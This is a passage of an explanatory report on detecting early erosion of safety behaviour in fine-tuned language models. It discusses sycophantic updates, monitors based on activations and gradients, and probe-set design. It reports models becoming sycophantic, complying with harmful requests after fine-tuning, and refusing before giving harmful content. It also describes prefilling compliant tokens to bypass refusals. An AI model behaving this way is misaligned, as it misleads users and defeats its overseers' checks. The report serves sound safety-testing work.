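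Free conversation also covers situations that a list of harmful requests leaves out. Sycophancy appears when a user offers an opinion, a grievance or a plan, and it may take several turns to become obvious. A tester who finds one reply too eager can propose a worse idea and see whether the next reply is also approving.

An attentive reader may also notice small shifts in phrasing while the model still refuses the same requests. As with Border Inputs, though, different phrasing doesn't show that the change is harmful.

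Comparing each version with the one before can also miss a problem that builds up slowly. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March, weeks before the April update, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. So the update may have worsened a problem that had already begun. A tester used to the March version would have noticed only that it got worse.

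### Faults that Anthropic's users noticed

Anthropic's 2025 infrastructure faults are often told as another victory for human impressions over formal tests. They were losses of quality and not of safety, but they show what different kinds of checking can detect. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run Claude:

- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
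- From August 25, a configuration error sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- A change deployed at about the same time exposed a compiler fault that could remove the most probable token from consideration. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Users' complaints ranged from general remarks that Claude had got much worse to detailed bug reports, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints*. In its incident log, Anthropic thanked users for the detailed reports, which had helped it isolate the faults.

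However, Anthropic also says that its engineers normally do spot checks and try changes on a small group of users first. Those precautions didn't stop any of the three faults from reaching the public. The informal signal that worked came from a very large number of people using Claude for their own tasks over several weeks, rather than from quick checks.

A short check was likely to miss the routing fault. When the fault affected 0.8% of requests, ten independent requests would have included an affected one only about 8% of the time, and even then the answer might have looked fine. Asking all ten in one conversation would have helped even less, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, while the fault lasted had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

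Anthropic took weeks to make sense of the complaints. The earliest looked like the usual variation in user feedback, and the three faults caused different symptoms on different systems. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company didn't immediately connect them with a routine change it had made that day to how it distributed requests. Its privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

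Better formal tests might have found some of these faults sooner. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of software separately. Anthropic has since added an automatic test for unexpected characters, developed more sensitive evaluations and started running quality tests continuously on the systems customers use.

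### When staff missed the problem too

A later case shows that informal testing can also miss problems. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another wave of complaints to three changes in its products. At first, neither the company's tests nor its employees' everyday use of Claude had reproduced the problems.

One of the changes was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting the reasoning on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard for staff to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic responded by asking more employees to use the exact version the public gets.

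Lambert (2025) suggests in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that people at leading laboratories often use clever prompts or special versions of a model, so their experience differs from the average user's. Even an expert who talks to a model all day can miss a fault that appears only in someone else's configuration.

Another of the three changes told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no regression in weeks of internal testing or in its usual evaluations. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop. People would struggle to see a difference that small in casual use, but a formal test with enough questions can measure it.

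### How far should a team trust an impression?

Even when testers are right, their impressions can be hard to act on. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before its release, and most of the numbers looked strong. He says models with odd behaviour are common, and testers can convince themselves that a model is good or bad. It isn't surprising, then, that a company trusts a favourable measurement over a tester's unease.

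In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, Jessica Hullman accepts that experts may detect subtle shifts better than benchmarks do. But she doubts that their judgements of a model's personality are stable, or that they reveal much about how risky an update is. Standards change as people learn what models can do, and two experts may disagree about the same reply. OpenAI's testers could have disliked a harmless change of tone just as much.

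False alarms are a problem for informal checks. When users complained in August 2024 that Claude had become less capable, Anthropic replied that its initial investigation had found no widespread issue and that it had not changed the model or the system running it (quoted in Willison, 2024). In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison (2025) thought one of the 2025 faults was notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

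Two or three well-known incidents are too few to show that anecdotes are usually right when they disagree with the data, a maxim of Jeff Bezos's that Lambert quotes. Companies write postmortems when something goes wrong in public, so if testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine, outsiders would probably never hear of it. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but its account doesn't include how often its testers objected to the others.

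That missing number greatly affects how a manager should respond to testers' objections. Suppose one update in ten is bad and testers object to 80% of the bad ones. If they also object to 40% of the good ones, because any new tone feels strange at first, only 18% of their objections concern a bad update. If they object to just 5% of the good ones, the figure is 64%, even though they catch the same share of bad updates.

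A team could measure its testers' false-alarm rate with little effort by giving them two unlabelled models to compare and sometimes making both the old version. This is much like Kaplan's comparison of two sets of answers from one model. If the testers report a difference just as often when the models are identical, the team should give their impressions little weight.

Testers can also check an impression by counting. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher at OpenAI had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its replies. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company then counted and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. This stylistic quirk was harmless, but the method would work for flattery too. A tester who feels that a model has become too agreeable can show the old and new versions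 the same twenty bad business plans and count how many each one praises.

### Brevity, informality or content?

Informality is the weakest explanation for why the engineer's check was insensitive. OpenAI's informal testers noticed a fault that its formal safety tests were not designed to find. But informal results are harder to interpret and easier to overrule, which is a serious drawback when someone has to decide whether to launch.

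Any short check can miss failures. Ten passes on randomly chosen prompts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, and a short conversation would probably have missed Anthropic's routing fault in early August, whatever the tester talked about. OpenAI's experts spent a long time with the model, so that case doesn't show that brief testing works.

The engineer's main problem is that she always asks the same standard questions, such as those about bombs and stolen cards, and records only whether the model refuses. Spending more time on them would reduce the effect of chance, but she would still be asking the same questions. If she spent the same few minutes making an unreasonable refund claim to the old and new models and then arguing with them, she might notice that the new one now agrees with whatever the customer says. She could easily miss a small change, but the conversation could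 at least reveal it.

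## Can measurements inside the model give earlier warning?

A refusal whose margin has fallen from 6 to 4 still looks like a refusal in the chat window. Someone with the model's files can also examine its weights, gradients and activations. Gradients give the size and direction of the adjustment that a training example would make to each weight. Activations are the numbers a model computes from a prompt on the way to its answer. Any of these might show erosion while the answers still look normal, but in most experiments so far, the internal numbers and the answers changed at about the same time.

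### Weights and gradients

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmless examples from Dolly and tracked how far its weights moved in directions linked to dangerous behaviour. Early in training, this movement rose from 0 to 6.0 on the paper's scale, while the model's safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The score later dropped below 1.0. The movement in the weights was an early sign of this collapse, but a team measuring the safety score at the same point would also have seen it falling.

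The evidence on gradients is second-hand. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports that Arnold and Lörch found in 2025 that when fine-tuning abruptly changes a model's alignment, its behaviour changes well after the overall size of the gradient has peaked. The peak would therefore give early warning, but a team can recognise it only once it has passed, and a large gradient may mean only that the model is learning something quickly, whether harmful or not.

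### How to find a trait direction

Work on activations is more detailed. In a model with seven to nine billion parameters, a token's activations at each layer are a list of about four thousand numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If the points for "behave safely" lie consistently to one side of the points for "ignore safety", the line from the second group to the first gives a direction for harmlessness.

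In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used seven such directions, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They did the following for each trait.

1. Write five system prompts that ask for the trait and five that ask for its opposite.
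2. Combine each prompt with the same 30 questions, and record the activations at one layer just before the model begins its answer.
3. Subtract the average for the opposite prompts from the average for the trait prompts, and scale the result to length 1. This is the trait direction, $d$.
4. During fine-tuning, stop every ten steps, run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average their activations.

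If $\bar{h}_0$ is that average before fine-tuning and $\bar{h}_k$ is the average at checkpoint $k$, the movement along the trait is

$$\Delta s_k = (\bar{h}_k - \bar{h}_0)\cdot d$$

The direction comes from the original model and stays fixed, so the seven movements show how far the model has drifted from its starting point. Nghiem and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that uses these seven numbers to estimate the share of the language model's answers that would be misaligned.

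The researchers fine-tuned four open models with LoRA, three times on each dataset. They used four datasets to calibrate the monitor: insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless set with some answers to harmful requests. They held back three others for testing: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. The number sequences didn't misalign these models.

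The test covered 468 checkpoints from 36 training runs. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers to 72 open questions were misaligned, and 217 met this threshold. The monitor missed four of them and raised five false alarms, so it classified 98.1% of the checkpoints correctly.

To check whether the monitor had learned only what those 72 questions measure, the researchers scored the same checkpoints with 140 different prompts and another judge. The monitor's classification of checkpoints as dangerous or not matched this second safety score for 96.4% of them. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed about a fifth of the checkpoints that were dangerous by the second score.

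### Does the alarm come before the answers change?

Measurements inside the model usually don't give earlier warning. The model became dangerous in 24 of the 36 runs. The monitor's alarm came before that point in four of these, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, and the median was zero. Nghiem and colleagues say that the monitor is mainly a way to screen checkpoints with little compute and doesn't consistently give advance warning.

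The design makes this result likely. The monitor was fitted to estimate the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, and its alarm was set at the same 6% that defines danger, so even a perfect monitor of this kind would have no lead. A lower alarm level would give earlier warnings but also more false ones. The danger label is also noisy, because 6% of 72 answers is between four and five, and one bad answer can decide whether a checkpoint counts as dangerous. A lead or lag of ten steps in a single run may therefore be due to chance.

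The monitor is still useful for screening. It only requires the model to process 115 prompts, without generating answers or having a judge score them, so a team could check every checkpoint and run a full behavioural test when the monitor flags a change. It may also detect changes that a particular test setting hides, since Kaplan found that readings from the same code changed while a reasoning model's answers did not.

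The direction in which the activations move matters more than the distance. An alarm based only on total distance missed 24% of dangerous checkpoints, and one based on seven random directions missed 44%. The researchers also trained each model on reckless and careful versions of stories about extreme sports, using the same prompts for both. In Llama, the careful stories caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones but no misaligned answers. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports the reverse case, in which training under a limit on drift restored harmful abilities with less drift than benign training caused.

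The monitor was much less reliable when conditions differed from those of its calibration.

| Condition | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| New datasets, same models and training method | 1.8% |
| No harmful advice or reckless sports in the calibration data | 68% |
| Training all the weights, not LoRA | 22% |
| A 14-billion-parameter Qwen, monitor calibrated on the smaller models | 100% |
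| The same Qwen after recalibration | 16% |
| A model already misaligned before the new training | 100% |

A team needs examples of dangerous drift to calibrate a monitor, so the retailer would have to deliberately produce several misaligned versions of its model before it could monitor the one it wants to sell.

Even then, the alarm might miss the engineer's main worry, that the model will refuse fewer harmful requests. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it on emergent misalignment and left refusals out of the score. They treated training on 5,000 Alpaca examples as benign because misaligned answers stayed below 6%. But Qi and colleagues found that training on Alpaca made models answer many more harmful requests, so the absence of an alarm is little evidence that refusals are intact.

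Wang and colleagues also found that a single internal feature, linked to toxic characters, became more active when as little as 5% of the training data was incorrect. They suggest using it to flag suspicious datasets. As training on benign examples repaired a misaligned model, the feature's activity tracked the misalignment score. The feature might therefore also show little activity in a model that now misbehaves only when a prompt resembles the bad data, though they did not test this.

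### Refusal activations and the margin

*RefusalGuard* measures refusals more directly. It identifies a small set of directions linked to refusal in the original Llama 3.1 8B, then measures how closely the activations for harmful prompts align with them, where 1 is a perfect match. Its main stress test trains a model on ten harmful examples. The table shows how alignment with the refusal directions and the attack success rate changed during ordinary fine-tuning. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

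| Checkpoint | Alignment | Attack success rate | Share of total alignment loss | Share of total margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 11% | 21% | 22% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 17% | 43% | 45% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 23% | 64% | 62% |
| 700 | 0.68 | 31% | 82% | 80% |
| 1000 | 0.63 | 41% | 100% | 100% |

The model's behaviour had already worsened when a shift in its activations was first recorded. By the first checkpoint after the start, it complied with 11% of harmful requests, up from 7%. No recorded checkpoint shows damage inside the model without damage in its answers.

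But the alignment fell almost exactly in step with the margin. If that holds for other models, measuring alignment would be most useful on saturated probes. A model with a margin of 6 could lose half a unit, as this one did by checkpoint 100, and its failure rate would rise only from 0.25% to 0.41%. Few behavioural tests could detect that rise, but the change in activations might be as visible as it was here. The experiment can't confirm this, because the model's initial failure rate was 7%, high enough for small losses in margin to show up in behaviour.

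An internal reading could also need fewer prompts than a behavioural test, but this is unclear because the published readings have no margins of error. A behavioural test would need about 800 independent prompts per version to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 7% from one of 11%.

### Predicting slow forgetting from training order

In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) looked for a signal that predicts future losses without using any of the old data. He distinguishes fast forgetting, in which performance on the old task collapses within a few updates, from slow forgetting, in which it declines slightly with each update.

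The method starts from the fact that a network trained on task A and then task B ends up with different weights from one trained on B and then A. Let $g_A$ be the gradient of the error on task A, and $H_A$ its curvature, which describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. One training step on A changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_A$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At this new position, the gradient for B is no longer $g_B$ but approximately $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$. After one step on each task, the two orders give

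$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_B g_A$$

$$\theta_{BA} \approx \theta - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_A g_B$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\left(H_B g_A - H_A g_B\right)$$

The expression in parentheses, the Lie bracket of the two tasks, measures how much the order of two small steps matters. The term $H_A g_B$ is large when training on B moves the weights in directions where the error on A curves steeply. This term accounted for most of the predictive power.

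Order matters for forgetting because a network that learns A last finishes close to its best performance on A. The difference in A's error between learning A first and learning it last therefore almost equals the damage from learning B after A. Kwapong confirmed this and says it is nearly true by construction. It was less obvious that a formula for two tiny steps could predict the outcome of several hundred.

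To compute the signal without old data, he stored the weights and the gradient for A when training on A ended, along with the 20 directions in which A's error curved most strongly and the amount of curvature in each. During training on B, he estimated A's current gradient from this summary and the distance the weights had moved. He then checked how well the signal from the first 20 steps, about 5% of the training on B, ranked 100 runs by eventual forgetting.

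The networks were small image classifiers with fewer than 300,000 parameters, each trained to tell two kinds of picture apart. The table gives rank correlations with the final loss, where 1 is a perfect ranking. "Retesting" means measuring the change in error on the old training data over the same 20 steps.

| Pictures | Slow: stored signal | Slow: retesting | Fast: stored signal | Fast: retesting |
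|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), well learned | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), half learned | −0.12 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The clothing result for slow forgetting is the best evidence in this group that an internal measurement can give earlier warning than a test. After 20 steps, the error on the old task had barely changed, so a retest could detect little, whereas the bracket measures how fast damage is building up. But this is also the most favourable case, since the two methods tied on digits and the difference on well-learned photographs was within the noise. The losses were also small, averaging about 1% of accuracy.

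Retesting on only a few old examples, which is closer to what the retailer's engineer does, worked much worse. With ten stored examples, the correlations for slow forgetting were 0.12 on digits, 0.29 on clothing and −0.35 on well-learned photographs. The results with fifty examples were little better.

When forgetting was fast, the weights soon moved so far that the stored summary no longer described the old task at the new weights. The problem was different on photographs, which the network had only half learned (78% accuracy). The error on A still had a steep slope, so moving along it could raise or lower performance, and the bracket has no term for that. The stored signal also got worse with age. When networks learned five tasks in a row with slow forgetting, its correlation on clothing fell to 0.27, compared with 0.62 for retesting.

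This may not carry over to refusals. In Kwapong's slow setting, each task had its own two outputs, while in the fast setting all tasks shared the same two. A language model uses the same vocabulary to refuse a question about bombs and to explain a refund, which looks more like the fast setting. The summary also takes up 22 times as much space as the model, or about 176 billion numbers for a model with eight billion parameters.

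### An internal signal can be saturated too

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* that an internal measurement can look perfect in a model that has lost nearly all its refusals. They fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful requests with harmful answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using only each model's activations.

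Each classifier's score was its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. In the later layers, the AUC stayed above 0.97 for all three models, almost the same as before fine-tuning. Yet the fine-tuned models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in a cybersecurity test.

To write working malware, a model has to represent the fact that the user asked for malware. The information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones helps a model answer them as well as refuse them, so harmful training creates no pressure to remove it. Like the engineer's bomb question, the classifier scored near its maximum and gave the tester almost no information.

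The researchers trained a new classifier for each version, so each classifier could find whatever pattern still separated the requests. They point out that the result doesn't prove the original safety mechanism survived. A fixed direction from the original model, like those Nghiem and colleagues used, might have shown a change where the new classifiers did not.

A measurement taken closer to the model's reply can also mislead. In one of the fine-tuned models, Tian and colleagues recorded the probability that the reply would open with a refusal. For 22 of 32 requests where this probability was above 90%, the model refused at first and then gave harmful content. A tester who looked only at the first words would have counted those replies as safe.

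Activation measurements are also an imperfect guide when comparing different models. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) scored 14 models on how clearly their activations separated harmful requests. Models with higher scores tended to comply less, but the correlation of −0.55 explains only about 30% of the variation. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.2 1B had nearly the same score, 4.66 and 4.55, but Gemma complied with 5% of 20 harmful requests and Llama with 57%.

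### Who can take these measurements?

As Kaplan points out, outside evaluators of closed models can't read the activations, and neither can API customers. If the retailer uploaded its refund conversations to a hosted fine-tuning service, its engineer could examine only the model's answers. The provider could run the measurements for her, and could calibrate one monitor and reuse it for many customers who use the same model and training method.

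If the team fine-tuned an open model on its own machines, the engineer could read everything inside the model, but some methods need preparation. Trait directions require a copy of the original model, and the monitor requires checkpoints saved during training. Kwapong's summary requires data from the old task when training on that task ends. Only the developer who did the safety training is likely to have that data, so the engineer would have to build a substitute from her own examples of refusals.

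## How should a probe set be built to detect early erosion?

The retailer's engineer could make her check far more sensitive by changing which prompts she uses and how she counts the answers. The evidence for the eight steps below comes from separate studies, some of which concern knowledge questions rather than safety, so the procedure as a whole is still a proposal.

### What better probes can achieve

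Suppose a change lowers a model's margin by 0.5 on every prompt, which multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by about 1.65. The table compares three ways of testing the old and new versions. The canonical prompts start at a margin of 6 and the borderline prompts at 0.

| Test given to each version | Expected unsafe answers before | Expected unsafe answers after | Chance of detecting the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
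| 10 canonical prompts, once each | 0.02 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 10 canonical prompts, 40 times each | 1.0 | 1.6 | 8% |
| 40 borderline prompts, 10 times each | 200 | 249 | 94% |

With the engineer's ten questions, the chance of seeing any failure rises only from 2.4% to 4.0%, so an alarm is almost as likely when nothing has changed. Asking them 40 times each barely helps, because she would have to wait for four failures to keep false alarms below 5%. On the borderline prompts, the pass rate falls from 50% to about 38%. Dividing that drop by its standard error gives

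$$\frac{0.500-0.378}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.500\times0.500}{400}+\dfrac{0.378\times0.622}{400}}}\approx 3.5$$

A drop of 3.5 standard errors is very unlikely to be chance. An equally clear result from canonical prompts would require about 32,000 answers from each version.

This assumes that every prompt loses the same amount of margin, but the conclusion holds even if that assumption is quite wrong. 400 answers to canonical prompts would give the same signal only if those prompts lost about 2.7 of margin, more than five times as much as the borderline ones. Uneven losses among the borderline prompts matter less. If those losses had a standard deviation of 0.5, as large as the average loss, the signal would still be about 3.1 standard errors.

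A more serious problem is that a change to a model can affect its behaviour in one situation but not in another. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with compressed copies. In the first test, each model received a harmful request and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it then continued. In the second, it received a jailbreak prompt, worded to get past its refusals, and wrote the whole reply itself. The compressed copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful content more often than the original in the first test (24.2%, up from 18.0%) but showed no clear change in the second. The copy of Llama-3.2-3B was unchanged in the first test and complied 10 points less often in the second. A probe set of forty borderline prompts of one kind could easily have missed either change.

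### 1. State the behaviour and the smallest loss that matters

The engineer should first write down what the model must keep doing, such as declining to help with fraud or to reveal another customer's details. She should also decide how to score partial help, because the scoring rule can make a regression appear or disappear. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested how well three versions of GPT followed instructions. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points under scoring that tolerated small differences in format.

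The smallest loss that matters determines the size of the test. A loss of 0.5 would raise unsafe answers from 10% to about 15% on a request the model usually declines. For borderline prompts, the number of answers needed from each version, for an 80% chance of detecting a loss of $\delta$, is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{63}{\delta^2}$$

That comes to about 250 answers for a loss of 0.5 and 1,000 for a loss of 0.25.

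A probe set should also include harmless requests, scored separately, so that refusing more of everything doesn't count as an improvement. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, models that did better on two sets of harmful requests tended to do worse on a set of innocent requests that look harmful (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). Kaya's Llama copy also refused more benign requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had become more cautious without getting better at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

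### 2. Collect prompts across harm types, contexts and settings

A single safety score can't measure every kind of safe behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Across eight benchmarks, one trait explained 47% of the variance between models, and three explained 77%. They called these three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, so forty refusal prompts would probably reveal little about whether a model had become less honest.

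The evidence for the third trait is weaker. It comes from two benchmarks, AdvBench and a set of health questions, which are the only two of the eight scored by matching strings of text. Their results may correlate partly because they share this scoring method. The researchers say they can't clearly tell from their data whether there are two traits or three.

Contexts and settings should vary too, because conditional misalignment appears only with certain cues and reasoning can hide a change. The engineer should run most of her prompts with the shop's system prompt and the reasoning setting her customers will get, and include some that resemble the fine-tuning data. For example, she might write prompts in which a customer asks for a former partner's delivery address, or asks whether a warranty covers something it doesn't.

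Each extra group requires more answers and raises the chance of a false alarm. Detecting a loss of 0.5 in each of four groups separately takes about 1,000 answers per version. Testing each group at the 5% level gives a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, so each test should use a stricter threshold.

### 3. Sample the unchanged model and keep borderline prompts

Nobody can reliably tell by reading a prompt whether a model will respond to it consistently. Larsen tried to predict unstable prompts from features such as length and alarming words, with only moderate success (0.73, where 0.5 is chance). So the engineer has to run each candidate prompt repeatedly on the old model, at the temperature her customers will get. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1, 5% of harmful prompts drew more than one verdict across five runs at temperature 0, and 24% did at temperature 1.

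A reasonable start is to run each prompt 20 times and keep those with between 4 and 16 safe answers. A prompt that the model really passes 95% of the time would be kept by chance less than 2% of the time. Three runs are enough to find Border Inputs, but 14% of prompts with a 95% pass rate would give mixed answers and be kept. Even with 20 runs, some of these prompts will get in, and their pass rates will tend to rise on the next test, which could mask a real loss. The engineer should therefore discard the screening answers and collect a fresh baseline from the old model.

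Building the probe set will require many candidate prompts. Depending on the model, between 7% and 12% of Larsen's prompts did not get the same verdict in at least 80% of runs, so finding forty like them would take roughly 330 to 600 candidates. The share of usable questions also varies widely between knowledge tests. Xu and Wu screened 30 questions from each of several benchmarks and found only 2 from the widely used MMLU-Pro that any of their models answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time, compared with 13 from the newer SuperGPQA.

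There is some direct evidence that borderline refusals fail first. Kaya cites work by Razan and Shivam, who compared models before and after 4-bit compression and found that the refusals that were lost had been the weakest in the original model. The same pattern would appear if every refusal lost the same amount of margin, so the finding supports using borderline prompts but doesn't show the order in which models forget.

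The main drawback of this step is that models often respond inconsistently where people disagree about the right answer. In Larsen's data, 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted material were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking. A screen that chose prompts based only on instability would therefore keep many requests for song lyrics. If the new model then reproduced more lyrics, the engineer's colleagues might reasonably disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

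Kaplan accepted a question only if no reasonable reviewer would dispute which answer was safe. She can still get borderline prompts under that rule by making clearly harmful requests harder for the model to refuse, for instance by burying them in a longer message. With an open model, she can also supply the start of a compliant reply, as Kaya did. The original Qwen2.5-3B almost never complied with his harmful requests when it wrote its own opening, but it continued into harmful content 18% of the time when he supplied the first eight tokens. The right answer stays just as clear, but such a prompt measures how easily someone can bypass a refusal, which ordinary customers won't try to do.

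### Can she use a published set?

Two large studies have already used item response theory to find informative safety prompts, which may save the engineer this work. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three 25-item tests, one for each trait, from eight benchmarks with 5,255 items, and tried them on models left out of the fitting. The refusal test estimated a model's full result with a typical error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for randomly chosen items. For contextual harm, the selected items did little better than random ones (0.065 compared with 0.067).

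They also tried adaptive testing, which works like this:

1. Start with a rough estimate of the model's ability.
2. Ask the item that is most informative at that ability.
3. Update the estimate from the answer and choose the next item.

About ten adaptive items were enough to estimate scores on three of the eight benchmarks, with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The advantage faded as tests got longer, and with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight.

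Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on one set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 were almost five units apart. Part of this gap comes from the change of scale, since converting the two scores to log-odds already puts them 3.8 apart. Rescaling also doesn't remove noise. A score of 0.999 on 1,000 items means one unsafe answer, so the top model's estimated ability depends heavily on a single reply.

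Short tests can reveal a swapped model too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calculated that a 40-item test could distinguish 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark, which would let a customer notice if a provider replaced the model behind an API. The test also caught 84% of runs in which a system prompt had told a model to be extremely cautious throughout. However, that instruction typically moved the estimated ability by 1.69 units, and early erosion may move it much less.

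The trouble for the engineer is that an item which separates different models may not separate one model from its own eroded version. In item response theory, if a model's ability falls by $\Delta\theta$, its margin on item $j$ falls by

$$\delta_j = a_j\,\Delta\theta$$

The discrimination $a_j$ comes from differences between models, which reflect their developers' policies as well as their safety. If one company trains its models to quote song lyrics and another forbids it, a lyrics prompt would separate the two companies' models perfectly, but fine-tuning on refund conversations might not change how either company's models respond to it. A question about a former partner's parcels might get similar answers from every original model, yet those answers might be the first to change during fine-tuning.

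"Borderline" also means something different in these fits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took one answer per model at temperature 0, so a 50% pass rate at some ability means that about half of the models at that ability pass the item. Each of those models might give the same answer every time.

Evidence suggests that the gap is real. Of the 41 pairs that the 40-item test could not separate, 24 were snapshots or size variants from the same vendor, and a model and its eroded copy are even more closely related. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked older and newer versions of Llama and Qwen the same 2,000 knowledge questions, ten times each. On the 431 questions where both families had room to show a change, the correlation between their changes was only 0.11, so knowing which questions Llama's update had affected barely helped predict which ones Qwen's had. The study compared developers'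 upgrades, not eroded models, but the result still makes it risky to borrow probes from another model. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that item parameters are specific to the set of models that produced them. A published probe set is a good source of candidates, but the engineer still has to test them on her own model.

### 4. Test the candidates on deliberately eroded checkpoints

The direct way to find prompts that detect early erosion is to test them on mildly damaged copies of the old model. The engineer could fine-tune one copy on ordinary instructions and stop early, train another on customer-service data with a few bad answers mixed in, and compress a third. She should then run a large test with other prompts to confirm that each copy has become less safe. She also needs controls that should show no regression, such as a second batch of answers from the old model and an 8-bit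 copy. She should keep the prompts whose pass rates fall on the damaged copies and stay stable on the controls.

Parts of this have precedents. Kaplan calibrated his whole test on models trained with known shares of harmful advice. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a small Hindi model, kept the benchmarks whose scores tracked progress across training checkpoints and dropped the noisy ones. Neither selected individual safety prompts by how they responded to erosion.

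Luck is a bigger problem here than in the first screen. If the engineer runs an unaffected prompt with a 50% pass rate ten times before and ten times after, its pass rate will appear to fall by 30 points or more about 13% of the time. Out of 200 useless candidates, about 26 would look sensitive. With 50 answers each time, the share drops to about 0.2%, but 200 candidates then require 20,000 answers for a single eroded copy and its baseline.

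Items selected for strong results usually look better than they are. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used half of their models to pick the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards the average raised this to 68%. Similarly, Kaplan chose self-interest as a topic because it had dropped by 18 points, but the drop was 12 points when he wrote new questions. The engineer should therefore estimate the set's sensitivity on an eroded copy of the model that she did not use to choose the prompts.

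That copy should also come from a different kind of training. A probe set tuned to one kind of damage may miss other kinds, as the activation monitor did when its calibration data were too narrow.

### 5. Score the margin where log-probabilities are available

A pass or a fail throws away most of what the model computed. If the engineer can read the probability of each possible next token, she can estimate the margin directly:

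$$\hat m = \ln\frac{\text{total probability of tokens that open a refusal}}{\text{total probability of tokens that open a compliant reply}}$$

Canonical prompts are saturated only when testers count passes and fails, so measuring probabilities makes these prompts useful again. A fall from 6 to 5.5 on the bomb question is almost impossible to see in the replies, but a tester can detect it from the probabilities without repeated sampling.

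The list of tokens may not need to be long. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) scored replies by a similar margin and tried several word lists on 60 examples from Llama 3.1. A list of five entries, including "Sorry" and "Sure", separated successful from failed attacks about as well as the longer ones. Few of the attacks had succeeded, so the paper treats this only as a sanity check.

Margins respond to severe damage. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models on harmful examples, the probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07, a loss of at least 2.7 in log-odds for every model. Detecting smaller losses is a harder test for them. Because a reply can open with a refusal and still turn harmful, the engineer should also score a sample of complete replies.

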